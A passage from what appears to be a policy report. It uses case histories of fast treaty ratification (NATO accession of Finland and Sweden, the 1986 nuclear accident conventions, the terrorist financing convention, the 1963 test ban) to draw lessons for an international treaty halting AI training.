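The Danish government introduced its proposal on 2 June, while Türkiye was still blocking the invitation. It asked the Folketing, the Danish parliament, to consent in advance to two draft protocols, which were printed in the resolution. The consent applied only if all the members signed and the final wording matched the drafts in all essentials. Otherwise the government would have to ask the Folketing again. The foreign affairs committee reported the same day, and the Folketing (2022) adopted the resolution on 7 June. The protocols were signed four weeks later, and Denmark deposited its ratification within hours. In its *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om Danmarks ratifikation* (2022), the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs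 said it hoped an early ratification would encourage other members to ratify quickly too.

Norway's government also asked parliament for advance consent on 23 May 2022, five days after Finland and Sweden applied (*Government seeks Storting's approval for Swedish and Finnish Nato membership*, 2022). The parliament, the Storting, voted 98 to 4 on 16 June to approve any protocols "in general accordance with the drafts submitted" (Storting, 2022).

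Iceland's parliament had already voted on 7 June, so only the paperwork remained when the protocols were signed. On the day of the signing, certified copies reached the foreign ministry in Reykjavik around noon, and the president signed the instruments shortly afterwards. The instruments left for the United States on an Icelandair flight at about five o'clock, and the ambassador handed them over in Washington at nine the next morning, according to *Iceland accepts the protocols on the accession of Finland and Sweden* (Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2022).

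Counting from signature slightly understates how long these countries took, because they started before the signing. Denmark took 33 days and Norway 45 from the day the government went to parliament to the day of deposit, which is close to the median for countries that started after the signing. The Danish parliament needed only five of those 33 days. Most of the rest was spent waiting for NATO to finish, and the parliamentary stage added nothing to the total.

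Denmark could safely ask its parliament to vote on a draft because NATO had circulated the text in May and had used identical wording for earlier members. Governments could do the same for an AI halt if they settled the text early enough. A treaty written from scratch is more likely to change in the last days of negotiation, and a parliament that had approved an older draft might then have to vote again.

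### Canada and Britain ratify without a binding vote

The protocols require only that each government give notice of its acceptance, and domestic law decides whether parliament votes first. News reports often said incorrectly that all 30 parliaments had to ratify.

Canada's cabinet can authorise ratification, and on 26 May it issued orders letting the foreign minister ratify the protocols as soon as they existed. This cut the process from the usual months to hours, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Canada first ally to ratify NATO membership bids from Sweden, Finland* (2022). China Daily's *Canada swiftly ratifies protocol for Finland, Sweden's NATO bid* (2022) reported that the House of Commons had unanimously expressed its support and that the minister checked with opposition members on the day of ratification. The House had already closed for the summer, so members received the two protocols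 only after Canada had ratified them, in a formal presentation recorded by openparliament.ca.

Britain skipped its usual waiting period. Under section 20 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either House can object. Section 22 allows a minister to ratify without the wait in exceptional cases. The foreign secretary, Liz Truss, invoked section 22 on 6 July 2022, the day she laid the protocols (Truss, 2022). She explained in the House of Commons debate *NATO Accession* (2022) that too few sitting days remained before the summer recess. Britain deposited its ratification on 8 July.

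Foreign Secretary Liz Truss argued that applying had exposed Finland and Sweden to possible Russian retaliation, and that quick British ratification would encourage others. She also cited support from all the main parties. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets ministers ratify a treaty without the usual scrutiny period in exceptional cases, unless either House has already voted against it. Because the act does not define "exceptional", a government can use this power to ratify any treaty it considers urgent very quickly. The UK Parliament lists only three uses of it, two for the Finnish and Swedish accession protocols and one for a 2025 agreement with France on dangerous journeys. A government that used it for a disputed treaty would face much stronger complaints about scrutiny.

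### What Türkiye obtained

Türkiye accused Finland and Sweden of tolerating groups it regards as terrorists. These were mainly the PKK, a Kurdish militant organisation, and the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric based in the United States whom Türkiye blames for a failed coup in 2016. Türkiye also wanted an end to restrictions on arms sales.

The three countries settled on the text published as the Swedish government's *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022) on 28 June. Finland and Sweden made several commitments:

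- They would not support Gülen's network or two Kurdish groups in Syria, the YPG and PYD.
- They would deal quickly and thoroughly with Türkiye's extradition requests.
- They confirmed that they had no arms embargo against Türkiye, and Sweden was changing its export rules for NATO members.
- They would back Türkiye's involvement in EU defence projects.

The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) observed that Türkiye's original demands remained, in more general language about fighting terrorism. Türkiye also received an American promise of new warplanes, according to The Vibes' *Sweden, Finland hold accession talks at Nato headquarters* (2022).

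In return, Türkiye agreed to support the invitation at the Madrid summit. It did not promise to ratify the accession protocols, so it still had a second veto. The day after the deal, it said it would seek the extradition of 33 people, as The Vibes' *Turkey seeks extraditions from Finland, Sweden under Nato deal* (2022) reported. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan soon warned that his parliament might refuse the protocols if the two countries did not keep their commitments. Their foreign ministers replied that the memorandum contained no list of people to extradite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO nations sign accession protocols for Sweden and Finland*.

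Türkiye objected mostly to Sweden's membership. By February 2023, Erdoğan was signalling that he might let Finland in alone. Reporters raised this possibility with Stoltenberg in All Things Nordic's *NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg new statement on Finland and Sweden's membership* (2023). NATO had drawn up a separate protocol for each country, so Türkiye could ratify one and withhold ratification of the other. As a result, Finland joined 11 months before Sweden. The Swedish parliament approved membership in March 2023 by 269 votes to 37, but Sweden still needed two more ratifications.

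By July 2023, Sweden had amended its constitution, changed its terrorism laws and resumed arms exports to Türkiye. At a summit in Vilnius that month, it also agreed to yearly ministerial meetings on security and promised to support Türkiye's stalled bid to join the EU, according to a joint statement published by NATO (2023). Erdoğan agreed to send the protocol to parliament and work with legislators towards ratification. Biden (2023) welcomed this in *Statement from President Biden on President Erdogan's Commitment to Advance Sweden's NATO* and offered to work with Türkiye on defence. Türkiye took another 200 days to deposit its ratification, on 26 January 2024. The US government approved a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Türkiye the same day.

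Türkiye bargained separately over the invitation, the submission to parliament and the ratification. Negotiators facing a holdout should probably ask for a commitment to ratify by a fixed date, although a government cannot always get its parliament to approve.

### What Hungary obtained

Hungary's aims are less clear. On the day of the signing, it said that Finland and Sweden could count on it, according to a caption in *Finland, Sweden sign to join NATO but need ratification* (Emmott and Siebold, 2022). It then repeatedly postponed the vote. Members of the governing party complained that Swedish and Finnish politicians had insulted Hungary by criticising its democracy. Hungary's procedures were not the obstacle, since it had ratified Montenegro's protocol in 53 days, faster than all but three other members.

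Hungary ratified Finland's membership in March 2023, four days before Türkiye. It was the last member to ratify Sweden's. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, visited Budapest on 23 February 2024, and the two governments announced that Hungary would buy four more Swedish Gripen fighter jets. The Hungarian parliament voted for Swedish membership three days later. Hungary paid for the jets, so they were a smaller gain than what Türkiye received. The visit may have mattered as much as the jets, because it let the Hungarian government show that Sweden had treated it with respect.

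### Why unanimity gave them this power

Each of the 30 members could keep the applicants out by doing nothing. Delay did little harm to Türkiye and Hungary, while Finland, Sweden and the other 28 members badly wanted the process to end. In that position a government can ask for things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as fighter jets or help with an EU application. In Slovakia in 2011, a domestic opposition party bargained this way and settled for an early election within two days. A government bargaining with other governments can hold out much longer, since no other country can vote it out of office.

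A threshold like the ESM's would have removed the problem, but NATO could hardly have used one. Every member promises to defend every other, and a state cannot be made to defend a newcomer it has not accepted. That reason for unanimity would not apply to an AI halt, because each country would mainly be restricting training on its own territory. But any state whose ratification was required would still have the kind of leverage Türkiye had. If the halt could not work without China or the United States, either could ask for trade concessions or arms sales in exchange for ratifying.

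North Macedonia's accession suggests that settling disputes before signature can speed up ratification. Greece had kept the country out for years in a dispute over its name. The two countries settled the dispute before NATO's members signed the accession protocol, and Greece then became the first to ratify it, 15 days after signature.

### The assurances that covered the gap

Finland and Sweden had announced that they were joining NATO, an alliance against Russia, but could not invoke its defence clause until they were members. They asked for protection in the meantime.

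Britain signed declarations with Finland and Sweden on 11 May, a week before they applied. Under each declaration, if one country were attacked, the other would help on request, in ways that "may include military means". The *UK-Sweden Political Declaration of Solidarity* is, by its own terms, not legally binding. DW reported that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not specify whether Britain would send troops when asked.

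On 16 May 2022, Denmark, Iceland and Norway promised to help Finland and Sweden "by all means necessary" if anyone attacked either country before it joined NATO (Norwegian government, *Nordic support for Finland and Sweden*, 2022). NATO added exercises in the region. After the allies signed the accession protocols, both countries could also attend NATO meetings and see more of its intelligence.

Governments could give these assurances within days because no parliament had to approve them. The lack of parliamentary approval also made them weaker than Article 5, since a new government could have dropped them. Russia attacked neither country, but that does not prove that the assurances deterred it, because much of its army was occupied in Ukraine.

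Governments could similarly promise not to allow large training runs while their parliaments considered a treaty on an AI halt. This promise would be harder to keep than the Nordic ones. Denmark would have had to act only if someone attacked its neighbours, but a government that promised a pause would have to restrain its own developers from the first day, without a treaty in force through which it could check that its rivals were doing the same.

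### Why this was an easy treaty to approve

The protocols that members of parliament had to read ran to about a page each, and only the country's name needed changing. The preamble opens in almost the same words as the protocol that admitted Greece and Türkiye in the 1950s, which NATO (2012) reproduces. There were no definitions to dispute and no inspection system to design.

NATO members were also extending a familiar obligation, as they had been committed to defending one another since 1949, and they already knew Finland's and Sweden's forces. Most members needed no new domestic law, and no industry stood to lose from the change.

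Support for accession was also close to unanimous. The US Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority, approved the protocols by 95 votes to 1, according to The Vibes' *US ratifies Finland, Sweden accession to Nato* (2022). Britain could skip its waiting period and Canada could do without a binding vote largely because hardly anyone objected.

An AI halt agreement would have none of these advantages. Its text would be new and technical, and it would need inspectors and domestic laws. The countries that train frontier models would have the most to give up, and their ratifications would matter most.

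## The conventions on nuclear accidents and terrorist financing, 1986 and 2001

Governments can respond to a shock faster if most of a treaty's text already exists. After the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, their experts built on earlier guidelines and agreed on two conventions in under four weeks. The first entered into force 184 days after the accident. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments already had a finished convention on terrorist financing. In six months it went from four parties to the 22 it needed to enter into force. In both cases the treaty entered into force well before many of the countries that mattered most had ratified it.

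### From Chernobyl to the signing

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Other governments therefore wanted, above all, to oblige states to warn each other of accidents. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft one agreement on early notification and another on emergency assistance.

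Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both drafts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session of the agency's member states adopted the conventions and opened them for signature on 26 September.

| Event | Date | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
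| IAEA board orders the drafting | 21 May 1986 | 25 |
| Experts start work | 21 July 1986 | 86 |
| Experts approve both drafts | 15 August 1986 | 111 |
| Adoption and first signatures | 26 September 1986 | 153 |
| Notification Convention enters into force | 27 October 1986 | 184 |
| Assistance Convention enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 306 |

The experts had earlier IAEA work to draw on. Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions* that the IAEA had had a plan for arranging help after accidents since 1959, and that in 1967 it circulated model agreements that countries could sign with their neighbours. It issued guidelines on mutual emergency assistance in 1984, and guidelines on which releases of radioactive material to report and what information to exchange in 1985. The IAEA's published drafting record reprints both sets of guidelines next to a working draft of each convention,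 so the experts probably had all four documents from the start.

The guidelines were not binding, and before the accident governments had been in little hurry to change that. According to the IAEA's record, Hungary's delegate told the special session it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus. The earlier work shortened the drafting, but only Chernobyl made governments want a treaty. The treaty texts that researchers have already drafted for AI may well save time too, but governments may well not want a treaty until a crisis occurs.

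### What the experts set aside

The hardest dispute was over which accidents a government would have to report. Many experts wanted to include accidents with nuclear weapons, and some wanted to include weapons tests. The American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them, and received new instructions only at the end of the four weeks. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may" report accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states then declared that they would do so voluntarily. When India ratified in 1988, it called the convention defective and said it was joining because of those assurances.

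Italy had a different objection. It wanted governments to report every accident, but the duty to notify applies only if an accident could affect another country's radiological safety, and the government where the accident happens makes that judgement first. Italy repeated the objection when it ratified in 1990.

Sweden's expert observed that the terms were rather general and that neighbouring countries might need to settle the details between themselves. France's expert thought a government could still withhold information to protect national security.

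Negotiators hurrying to finish an agreement on an AI halt might also make the rules for military projects voluntary, or leave them out. That would weaken a halt more than a warning system, because a government could move a banned training run into a military programme.

### How three signatures were enough

Under Article 12 of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the convention would enter into force thirty days after any three states consented to be bound. The article also let states consent by signature alone. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did this on 26 September, the day the convention was adopted. The IAEA counted thirty full days from then, so the convention entered into force on the thirty-first day.

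The Assistance Convention had the same threshold and waiting period, but only Norway consented to it by signature on the opening day. The Soviet Union ratified on 23 December, and Byelorussia and Ukraine, Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations, followed on 26 January 1987. In practice, the governments in Oslo and Moscow brought the convention into force, 153 days after it opened for signature.

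Countries often took longer to ratify the Assistance Convention than the Notification Convention, although both followed the same accident and opened for signature on the same day. Finland ratified the Notification Convention in 76 days and the Assistance Convention in 1,523. Sweden took 154 days and 2,098 days. Denmark consented to the Notification Convention at once but had still not ratified the Assistance Convention ten years later. The Assistance Convention covers legal immunity for foreign rescue teams and claims for damage they cause, and both Finland and Sweden attached declarations on these points. Such provisions can require changes to domestic law, which probably explains much of the difference.

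A low ratification threshold does not guarantee speed. The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1963, needed only five ratifications but took 14 years to enter into force, in 1977. The 1986 conventions also had a low threshold, but governments had a reason to ratify them quickly.

### How long the nuclear states took

The convention initially bound three countries, none of which had nuclear weapons. Two of them, Denmark and Norway, also had no nuclear power plants, so they could expect to receive warnings more often than give them.

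The table shows how long some of the main nuclear states took to ratify. The dates come from Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, part of the Dutch Treaty Database. The declarations of provisional application come from the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), a list of the parties and their statements.

| State | Deposit | Days from signature | Provisional application from signature |
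|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 23 December 1986 | 88 | Yes |
| Japan | 9 June 1987 | 95 | No |
| China | 10 September 1987 | 349 | Yes |
| India | 28 January 1988 | 486 | No |
| United States | 19 September 1988 | 724 | No |
| France | 6 March 1989 | 892 | No |
| Israel | 25 May 1989 | 972 | No |
| West Germany | 14 September 1989 | 1,084 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 9 February 1990 | 1,232 | Yes |

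Japan's figure makes it look faster than it was, because it did not sign until March 1987. Pakistan acceded in September 1989 without having signed. Belgium, which had several nuclear power plants, signed on the first day and ratified more than twelve years later.

The Soviet Union was the fastest of the nuclear-weapon states to ratify. It had the most reason to repair its reputation, since its silence about Chernobyl had prompted the convention. The United States, which had more power reactors than any other country, took almost two years.

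The typical signatory was slower still. The Dutch database lists 50 states that signed on the first day. Only 11 of them had consented to be bound within a year, and half had done so after three years and a day. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

Article 13 allowed states to apply the convention provisionally before it entered into force for them, and at least ten signatories declared on the first day that they would do so. China cited the urgency of nuclear safety. Britain promised to apply the convention as far as its existing laws and administrative arrangements allowed, which was probably enough because the duty mostly involved sending messages. North Korea signed three days later and also promised provisional application, but has never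 ratified.

This may be one reason ratification took so long, since a government that already applied the convention had little to gain from finding parliamentary time to ratify it. The United States and France made no such declaration, however, so for about two years neither had a duty under the convention to warn anyone.

This loose arrangement was tolerable for a warning system because each additional member made the system more useful, and a country lost little by joining before its rivals. But under an AI halt, early members would stop training while the others continued.

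### Why limits on reactors took longer

The two conventions require governments to share information and to consider requests for help. After a serious accident, the government responsible must notify affected states "forthwith", though with no deadline in hours, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then send details such as the cause, the quantity of radioactive material released and the weather forecast. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, states tell the agency which experts and equipment they could provide, but each decides whether to send them.

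Neither convention sets rules for building or running a reactor, allows inspectors into a plant, or requires anyone to shut one down. A draft resolution at the 1986 special session, recorded by the IAEA (1986), proposed that states examine binding safety standards for existing and new plants, with a possible role for agency staff in checking them. Drafts were to be ready for the IAEA's regular conference a year later, in September 1987.

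Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. The final conference lasted four days, according to the IAEA's *Closing Comments by the Director General*, but experts had been working on the text since 1992. The resulting Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl.

Its obligations are still fairly mild. Parties report on their own safety measures, and other parties review the reports at meetings in Vienna, an arrangement that Nuclear Engineering International describes as the main innovation. Under Article 6, the provision that comes closest to requiring a halt, governments are to review their existing plants, improve unsafe ones and, if they cannot, plan to shut them down as soon as practically possible. In timing a shutdown, they may take into account the country's energy needs and the social and economic effects.

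The thresholds also became stricter once the treaties covered how countries ran their own facilities. The last row of the following table shows a 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, with its threshold taken from the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2018).

| Convention | Opened for signature | Entry threshold | Days to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
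| Early Notification | 26 September 1986 | 3 states | 31 |
| Assistance | 26 September 1986 | 3 states | 153 |
| Nuclear Safety | 20 September 1994 | 22 states, 17 of them with a nuclear installation | 765 |
| Spent Fuel and Radioactive Waste | 29 September 1997 | 25 states, 15 of them with an operating nuclear plant | 1,358 |

The later treaties lacked the pressure of a recent disaster, so the thresholds do not explain the whole difference. But governments could have written safety limits in the summer of 1986, when the pressure was greatest, and they instead agreed to notify and assist one another. After an AI warning, they might likewise agree quickly to report dangerous incidents to one another but take years to agree on limits on AI training.

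### The Terrorist Financing Convention before and after the attacks

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* in December 1999. According to a summary of the convention, states must hold those who fund terrorists liable and provide for freezing and seizing their money. They can no longer cite bank secrecy to refuse cooperation. The convention would take effect thirty days after the 22nd ratification.

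In the 610 days between the terrorist financing convention's opening for signature and the attacks of 11 September 2001, 43 states signed it but only four became parties: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. Ratification then sped up sharply. The counts below are of deposits in the United Nations' treaty record, except for the last, which comes from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*.

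| Date | States that had joined |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2001 | 4 |
| 31 December 2001 | 16 |
| 11 March 2002 | 22 |
| 10 April 2002 (entry into force) | 28 |
| 11 September 2002 | 44 |
| 31 December 2002 | 64 |
| 31 December 2003 | 107 |
| 31 December 2004 | 132 |
| Latest total | 191 |

Antigua and Barbuda made the twenty-second deposit exactly six months after the attacks. The convention entered into force 211 days after the attacks. Signatures came even faster. Another 89 states signed before the end of 2001, 48 of them in the week of 10 to 16 November, when leaders and foreign ministers were in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate.

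Azerbaijan took 22 days from signature to deposit, Cuba took 27, and Monaco signed and ratified on the same day. But half of the 18 states that joined in those six months had signed before the attacks, so some of their approvals may already have been under way.

The terrorist financing convention entered into force 821 days after it opened for signature. The UN's 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, which also needed 22 ratifications, took 1,227 days without a comparable shock. A finished text allowed governments to start ratifying as soon as they wanted to, but did not by itself make them ratify.

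Many of the states that mattered most also joined this convention late. France joined 118 days after the attacks, Canada after 161, the United States after 288 and Russia after 442. The United Arab Emirates, from which associates had wired money to the hijackers, joined in September 2005. China had signed in November 2001 but ratified only in April 2006. Saudi Arabia, the home country of 15 of the 19 hijackers, ratified in August 2007. Ratification by Monaco or Palau counted as much toward the threshold as ratification by a country with a large financial centre, although Monaco does have a sizeable banking sector.

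The US Senate approved the convention on 5 December 2001, less than three months after the attacks. Congress still had to pass a law creating the new offences, which took more than twice as long. President George W. Bush signed the law on 25 June 2002, and the United States deposited its ratification the next day.

### Security Council Resolution 1373

Governments did not have to wait for these ratifications. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding obligations on every member state when it finds a threat to international peace.

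The resolution ordered all states to make funding terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets without delay. The Council took these duties largely from the 1999 convention but left out much of the rest, including the convention's definition of the acts that nobody may fund. It also set up a committee to monitor compliance and gave states 90 days to send their first reports. The Council called on states to join the convention as soon as possible but did not require them to.

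This makes the wave of ratifications weaker evidence than it seems that crises speed up ratification. By the time most states ratified, the Council had already required them to do much of what the convention required, so joining added fewer new obligations. States were also under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In October 2001 it made ratification the first of its new recommendations on terrorist financing. Countries that neglected its standards risked a public listing that could make foreign banks wary of them.

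A Security Council resolution would probably be the quickest way to bind every country to an AI halt, since it needs no parliamentary approval. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. In 2001 all five wanted roughly the same thing, but they might not agree so easily on a halt, which would restrict their own developers.

### Whether the fast ratifiers carried it out

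Little evidence directly compares fast and slow ratifiers, and the treaty records are only suggestive. Article 7 of the terrorist financing convention requires a state, when it joins, to tell the UN which offences its courts can try when they are committed abroad or against its interests. Azerbaijan, the first country to ratify after the attacks, sent this notice 964 days after ratifying, according to Overheid.nl's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*. Australia ratified eleven months after Azerbaijan and sent its notice within 28 days. A late notice suggests that a country ratified before finishing the follow-up work, though it does not prove that the country lacked the necessary law.

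In 2015 the Financial Action Task Force told the G20 that almost all of the 194 jurisdictions it had examined had made terrorist financing a crime, but only about one in six had ever convicted anyone of it. Convictions are an imperfect measure, since some countries may have few terrorist financiers to prosecute, and freezing money can work without a trial. Still, the gap between laws and convictions was large, and it had lasted for more than a decade after the wave of ratifications.

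Some states also joined on terms that left their obligations unclear. Bangladesh acceded in 2005 on the understanding that accession would not conflict with its constitution. Britain, Germany, Latvia, the Netherlands and Canada objected, and Germany said it was unclear which obligations Bangladesh would put first. Iran joined in October 2025 with several reservations. According to Overheid.nl, the United States objected to three of them on 5 November 2026 as incompatible with the convention's purpose.

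Slow implementation weakens a convention on terrorist financing, but the countries that comply can still freeze money and prosecute people. Weak enforcement would do more damage to an AI halt, because the dangerous training could continue in a single country that ratified quickly and then failed to enforce the ban.

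## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took ten days to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It entered into force 66 days after signature. Of the fast cases, this one is closest to an AI halt, because rival great powers agreed to stop a dangerous technical activity they were competing in. But they had been discussing a test ban for eight years, and they finished quickly only after leaving out underground tests.

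### Eighty-seven days or eight years

Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a history of the treaty with its text.

| Event | Date | Days before entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union first proposes ending tests | 10 May 1955 | 3,075 |
| Three-power talks open in Geneva | 31 October 1958 | 1,805 |
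| Voluntary testing pause collapses | 1 September 1961 | 769 |
| United States and Britain table two drafts | 27 August 1962 | 409 |
| Cuban missile crisis ends | 28 October 1962 | 347 |
| Soviet leader calls for a limited ban | 2 July 1963 | 100 |
| Moscow talks open | 15 July 1963 | 87 |
| Negotiators initial the text | 25 July 1963 | 77 |
| Signature in Moscow | 5 August 1963 | 66 |
| US Senate approves, 80 to 19 | 24 September 1963 | 16 |
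| President Kennedy ratifies | 7 October 1963 | 3 |
| All three powers deposit; entry into force | 10 October 1963 | 0 |

The treaty took 87 days counted from the opening of the Moscow talks, almost a year from the end of the Cuban missile crisis, or more than eight years from the first proposal. During the crisis, in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

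### The first talks and the voluntary pause

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with almost twice the predicted force, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. The following year, the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals. The Western powers would accept a test ban only as part of wider arms control, a condition the United States and Britain dropped in January 1959.

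In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to verify a nuclear test ban. They proposed a network of at least 170 monitoring posts. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested again that autumn. After early November, none of them tested for almost three years.

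The pause in testing was based on public statements, each with its own conditions. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing again. France, which had not promised to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb.

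The pause in nuclear testing gave the negotiators time, and by the spring of 1960 they had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The resulting crisis ended any chance of agreement at that month's Paris summit and delayed a test ban.

### The dispute over inspections

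Both sides accepted that their own instruments could detect nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. Underground tests were harder to identify because their seismic signals can look like those of earthquakes. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US government wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events each year, while the Soviet government maintained that instruments outside its territory were enough.

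The dispute was mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20. They later asked for eight to ten, and eventually indicated they could accept seven. Kennedy authorised his disarmament chief to settle for five. The Soviet Union never offered more than three, and at times it refused any. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the area to inspect and who would be on the teams.

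Each side had motives beyond the test ban. Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said the Western scientists who wanted them were part of a plan to bring in spies. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

After American underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which made it seem that a reliable ban would need many more inspections. According to the National Security Archive, the analysis was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. An AI halt would also depend on technical estimates, such as how much training a country could hide, and secrecy could keep errors in them from being found.

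### What the negotiators left out

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice between a draft treaty that banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, and one that banned all but underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet government rejected both.

Khrushchev changed his mind about the limited ban ten months later. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, he called for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow, and the British government sent Lord Hailsham, its science minister. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that the first meeting, on 15 July, lasted three hours and twenty minutes. The Western negotiators raised a complete ban first, but Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspections, and the talks moved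 on to the limited ban.

This left little to argue about. Two days later a drafting committee had agreed on the first article except for one point, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. The negotiators dealt with the other difficulties by dropping or softening them:

- The Americans gave up a clause that would have allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals.
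- The Soviet Union had wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances. The negotiators mentioned it only in their closing communiqué.
- The Americans wanted a right to withdraw if another country carried out nuclear explosions, meaning mainly China. The final text refers instead to "extraordinary events" that endanger a country's supreme interests, and requires three months' notice.

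The treaty, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has five short articles. It created no inspectorate, monitoring posts or international organisation. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy assured senators that it banned only tests "that we ourselves can police".

The treaty could also enter into force quickly because it had no waiting period and needed ratification only by the three powers that had negotiated it. According to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*, 91 states signed in London, but only 20 had deposited their ratifications there by the end of 1963. Italy took 490 days and Belgium 936. These late ratifications did not delay the treaty's entry into force, and France and China could not have delayed it by refusing to join.

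The speed of the agreement also caused friction with West Germany. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer complained that the Americans had not consulted him and feared that the treaty might imply recognition of East Germany.

Negotiators on an AI halt could save time in the same way by covering only training that governments can detect from outside, perhaps training in very large data centres. Developers might then move training to smaller or hidden sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

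### The fight in the US Senate

The treaty needed 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators voted. In June, the US disarmament director, William Foster, expected to win but thought it would be tough. According to *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact* (Meisler, 1963), some people predicted the worst Senate battle since the one over the League of Nations.

On 21 July, before negotiators in Moscow had finished the treaty, cabinet members met to plan their approach to Congress. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a paper weighing whether the ban was in the national interest. The CIA director, John McCone, objected that it was too late to ask that question and that a leak would embarrass the government. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) records that McNamara withdrew the idea, and that the others broadly agreed to prepare a paper arguing for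 the treaty instead. This was less reckless than it sounds, because officials had already spent years studying test bans. Still, it shows how hard it can be to reconsider an agreement once leaders have publicly backed it.

Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August. The Foreign Relations Committee held nearly three weeks of hearings and recommended approval by 16 votes to 1. The military case against the treaty came mainly from a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee, which had been holding its own hearings. A catalogue entry for the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Military aspects and implications of nuclear test ban proposals and related matters* shows that these began on 7 May. The subcommittee warned in its report of serious, perhaps even formidable, military disadvantages. Senator Stuart Symington, who had signed the report, vouched for its facts but called its conclusions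 "overly pessimistic" in answers printed in the Congressional Record (1963).

Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was the treaty's best-known opponent. He argued that the Soviet Union had learned a great deal from its recent tests and now wanted to stop the United States from catching up. He also feared that it could build a missile defence, abandon the treaty without warning and finish testing the system within a week, before the United States was ready to respond. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, replied that a typical weapon system takes three to eight years to develop, so a few months' delay in testing would matter little. Other scientists told the senators that missile defence depended mostly on radar and computers, which the treaty did not affect. These exchanges appear in *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the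 Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty.

#### The price of the military's support

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead. On 12 August they accepted the treaty on four conditions:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
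- strong nuclear weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing;
- better means of detecting other countries' tests.

Kennedy promised all four in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), dated 10 September. He added four more assurances, among them that the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war and did not recognise East Germany.

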